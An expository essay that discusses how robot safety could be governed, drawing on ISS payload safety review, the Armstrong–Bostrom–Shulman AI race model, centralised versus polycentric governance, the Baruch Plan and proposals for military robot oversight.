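A robot's builder lists each hazard in a report, with its causes, the safeguards against it and the tests that show those safeguards work. NASA's *Safety Review Process* (2015) describes three formal reviews, covering the preliminary design, the detailed design and the finished hardware. The review panel's chair signs the reports on critical and catastrophic hazards or defers them until the builder resolves the problem. The robot cannot launch without an approved safety certificate.

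A builder that cannot meet a requirement can ask for an exception. The panel may grant one if the design is equally safe in another way, but only the station's management can accept a greater risk. The country or company that owns the cargo ship also sets rules for what the ship carries. Once the robot is in orbit, the flight director decides urgent safety questions.

Launch is a strong point of control with one small gap. As a last resort, equipment that is safe to transport can travel with a yellow tag before the review of its use on board is complete.

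The system is also less centralised than it looks. Under agreements with NASA, some partners can use their own safety panels if their methods are at least as strict as NASA's. For low-hazard cargo, a partner can approve its own equipment and send the others a certificate, much as governments do with cars under mutual recognition. The receiving partner can still ask for the full file, and for more dangerous cargo it can require hazard reports from the start.

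The rules differ most in the Russian segment. NASA's *Safety Requirements Document* (2009) covered hardware from all the agencies, including Russia's, but the detailed rules for equipment in the Russian segment come from specifications that NASA negotiated with its Russian partner and from a separate Russian document. A robot cleared for the American segment must meet these additional requirements before it can work in the Russian one. Skybot F-850 travelled on a Russian Soyuz and stayed in the Russian segment, so Russia controlled both its launch and the area where it worked.

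NASA has the lead role on the station but cannot command Russia's space agency, Roscosmos. In 2024, NASA considered an air leak in a Russian tunnel much more dangerous than Roscosmos did. NASA could not order the tunnel sealed permanently, so the crew closed the hatch between the American and Russian segments whenever cosmonauts opened the tunnel.

### Why the partners accept the review

The station's partners are few and know one another well, and the workload is small enough for people to read the files. The payload panel handled 449 safety packages in its 2008 financial year, most of them at informal meetings. There are hundreds of robot makers outside the station.

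Every robot also has to reach the station by rocket, and a space agency whose robot fails the station's review has nowhere more lenient to send it. A shipowner who dislikes one registry, by contrast, can choose another.

The most important condition is probably that everyone lives in the same place, which changes each agency's incentives. In an invented example, an agency could save $5 million by skipping a test, but this would add a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a station worth $100 billion. The expected loss is $100 million. Even if the agency owned only a tenth of the station, its share of that loss would be $10 million, twice what it saved, and its astronauts could die as well. The agency would therefore expect to lose by skipping the test even if nobody caught it, whereas each side in the two-state game could gain by breaking the rule.

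Shared danger gives the agencies a reason to be careful, but they still make mistakes. In July 2021 Russia's Nauka module, which had brought the European Robotic Arm to the station, fired its thrusters by mistake a few hours after docking. It turned the station about one and a half times before controllers regained command. Russian officials blamed a software fault.

The space station's partners agreed to cooperate before any of their robots arrived. China is not a partner, and since 2011 American law has largely barred NASA from working with it directly. China built its own station, Tiangong, with its own robotic arm, and NASA's review panel has no authority there. The International Space Station is evidence that central review can work among partners who want a common project, but it offers little guidance for dealing with a rival that stays outside.

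### A race that the careless can win

Supporters of central control see an advantage in having fewer competitors. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman put this argument in mathematical form in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a paper about teams racing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has an ability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its progress is *c* − *s*, because precautions take time. The team with the most progress wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

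Suppose one team has ability 0.8 and chooses safety 0.5, so its progress is 0.3. Its rival has ability 0.6 but chooses safety 0.2, so its progress is 0.4. The rival wins although it is less able and less careful, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. At *e* = 1, the team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

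If none of the *n* teams knows anyone's ability, including its own, they all settle on the same safety level. To find it, let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount *x* below the others' level *s*. Its chance of winning rises by *x*/*μ*, and each extra victory is worth *e* × *s* to it. But the team would have won one race in *n* anyway, and each of those victories is now worth *x* less. The gain and the loss balance when

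*s* = *μ* / (*n* × *e*),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. The table gives the chance of disaster when *μ* is 1.

| Teams | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% |

A single team would have no rival to beat, so it would choose full safety. Lower enmity also reduces the risk a great deal, so an agreement to share the benefits might achieve much of what a merger would. The risk also falls when skill counts for more than cutting corners. If *μ* is 4, as it is in such a case, the risk for five teams at full enmity falls from 80 to 20 percent.

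More surprisingly, the race can become more dangerous when each team learns its own ability, because a team that knows it is weak cuts safety to catch up. With two teams, full enmity and *μ* at 1, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent, and the average risk stays at 67 percent if the teams also learn each other's abilities. At an enmity of 0.5, the risk rises from zero to 56 percent when teams learn their own abilities, then falls to 42 percent when they also learn each other's.

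Adding teams can sometimes lower the risk. When teams know only their own ability and care little about losing, with *e* at 0.05, the risk is 37 percent for two teams and 31 percent for five. The best of five teams is usually more capable than the best of two, so it has room to take more precautions.

The information in this model is about ability, not safety. The model does not include an inspector who publishes how carefully each team tested its work, or a regulator who stops a careless team from finishing.

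### How well the race fits robots

Some of these assumptions hold for robotics. Testing takes time, so a company that skips it can sell sooner. Enmity between armies is also real, and the Dutch defence minister described much the same pressure when he spoke of a prisoner's dilemma.

The model assumes that the first team to finish takes everything, which fits robots badly because the second company to build a warehouse robot can still sell it. Being first doesn't bring a lasting military advantage either. Russia and Ukraine have both fitted drones with software that resists jamming, and neither gained a permanent lead.

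The model's disaster also fits robots badly, because it ruins every team. A humanoid that falls on a worker injures that worker and probably reduces its maker's sales. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, Cruise lost its permits while its competitor Waymo kept operating. A careless robot company can therefore lose to a careful one, which can happen in the model only when the teams differ in progress.

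Software shared by millions of robots comes closer to the disaster in the model, since one bad update could do damage everywhere at once. But this is an awkward argument for central control, because if one project wrote the software for all robots, a single mistake or intrusion could reach them all. Several incompatible systems would limit the damage.

For most robots, then, the race model only weakly supports a single project. It better supports measures that make losing the race less painful or stop companies from gaining by skipping tests. Type approval already stops carmakers from gaining this way, without requiring them to merge.

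### Slowness, capture and single points of failure

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp used the history of other international bodies to compare centralised and decentralised governance of AI. They argue that a central institution can have more political power, avoid duplicated work, and keep governments from taking each question to whichever forum suits them best. A small country can also follow one set of meetings more easily than ten.

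But they warn that a central institution may be slow and brittle. In world trade talks, agreement has become harder as membership has grown. The first round, in 1947, involved 23 countries and took about seven months. The round that began in 1986 involved more than a hundred and took over seven years, though it also covered many more subjects. Robot software can change several times in a week, much faster than countries can negotiate agreements like these.

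A central authority can be brittle, meaning that it may be hard to repair or replace if it is badly designed. It is also a single target for capture. With one world authority, a manufacturer that wants weaker rules in forty countries has to persuade only one office instead of forty governments. Asimov's robot company was a central supplier, and it gave way to a single customer.

Other scholars have argued that several overlapping bodies can work well. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied police services around Indianapolis in the 1970s and found that small local departments often served residents at least as well as the large city force. She later argued for action on climate change at many levels. Robert Keohane and David Victor argued in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011) that a loose set of institutions can adapt more easily than one comprehensive treaty.

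Whether having several reviewers makes robots safer depends on whether each one can block a design. Suppose three independent authorities each miss a dangerous design one time in ten. If all three must approve it, the design gets through once in a thousand attempts. If approval from any one of them lets it be sold in every market, it gets through about 27 percent of the time. Requiring all three approvals would also block more safe robots by mistake. Robonaut faced something like this stricter arrangement, because both the safety panel and the owner of its rocket could stop it, while mutual recognition for cars is closer to needing only one approval.

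Overlap between governing bodies has helped in some of the earlier cases. California's vehicle department learned from another agency that a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian, and governments that could not agree on a landmine ban in Geneva wrote a treaty elsewhere. But the local police Ostrom studied had legal authority over the people they policed, whereas bodies that can only advise an army cannot stop it, however many there are.

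Cihon, Maas and Kemp point out that a central body also has to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Strict rules drive some states away, and those may be the states whose robots cause the most concern.

### The Baruch Plan

Governments tried to put a dangerous technology under central control at the start of the nuclear age. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, beginning with uranium mining, and would license and inspect other nuclear activities. States that broke the rules would be punished, and permanent members of the Security Council could not use their veto to avoid punishment.

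The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to stop making them and give up its stock, but only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying all bombs first. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and halt its own programme while the Americans still had their weapons. The Soviet plan would have required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb.

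On 30 December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan needed Soviet consent in the Security Council and never got it. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

It is hard to know whether better terms would have saved the plan. Stalin had already ordered an urgent bomb programme in 1945 and may have refused any inspection. But the Americans made refusal easier when Baruch added the rule against vetoes to an earlier government report. Dean Acheson, one of the officials behind that report, thought the addition would make Soviet acceptance impossible. Either way, the Soviet Union, whose participation mattered most, could defeat the plan by declining to join.

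A weaker arrangement later attracted far more members. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear facilities but does not own them. Nearly every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, which relies on the agency's inspections. The treaty won that support partly by letting five powers keep their bombs for the time being. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal and built a bomb.

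An authority over military robots would have a harder job than the atomic authority Baruch proposed. Nuclear bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, which only large and unusual plants can produce in quantity, and an authority that owned all the world's uranium mines could at least hope to notice a missing load of ore. Nobody could keep track of all the motors, cameras and small computers that drones need, because they are sold almost everywhere.

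### Proposals for an international body

Few proposals go as far as Baruch's. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith suggested an international AI organisation that would begin as an informal forum and help governments develop common policies. At first it would resemble the advisory Federal Robotics Commission that Calo wanted for the United States.

Gubrud and Altmann's scheme of sealed attack records for military robots would give an international body a narrower task, but governments would have to let inspectors examine their weapons. The space station's partners accept such checks because they want to fly their robots, but an army already has its drones and would get nothing comparable in return.

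*International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots*, a 2011 paper by Marchant, Allenby and colleagues, describes several options. A government could write ethical principles into its own military policy. States could change the law of war or the rules on when soldiers may fire, or they could negotiate a treaty. Softer measures, such as codes of conduct, would not need a treaty.

Their group included ethicists, lawyers and the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who thinks future robots might follow the law of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not have to shoot first to protect itself, and fear or anger need not affect its judgement. If Arkin is right, a strict ban could lead to more civilian deaths, while a code could allow such robots once tests showed they were safer. But armies could use the code's flexibility to justify inadequately tested weapons if he is wrong.

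Marchant and colleagues wanted governments to start discussing these options before armies deployed the weapons, but did not choose one themselves. They cited two similar appeals from autumn 2010, one from a UN human rights investigator and one from a workshop in Berlin.

Another UN investigator, Christof Heyns, went further in 2013, urging governments to suspend the development and use of lethal autonomous robots. He also proposed a high-level panel of experts to recommend a policy. Governments did not agree to a common suspension and held talks on the subject in Geneva instead.
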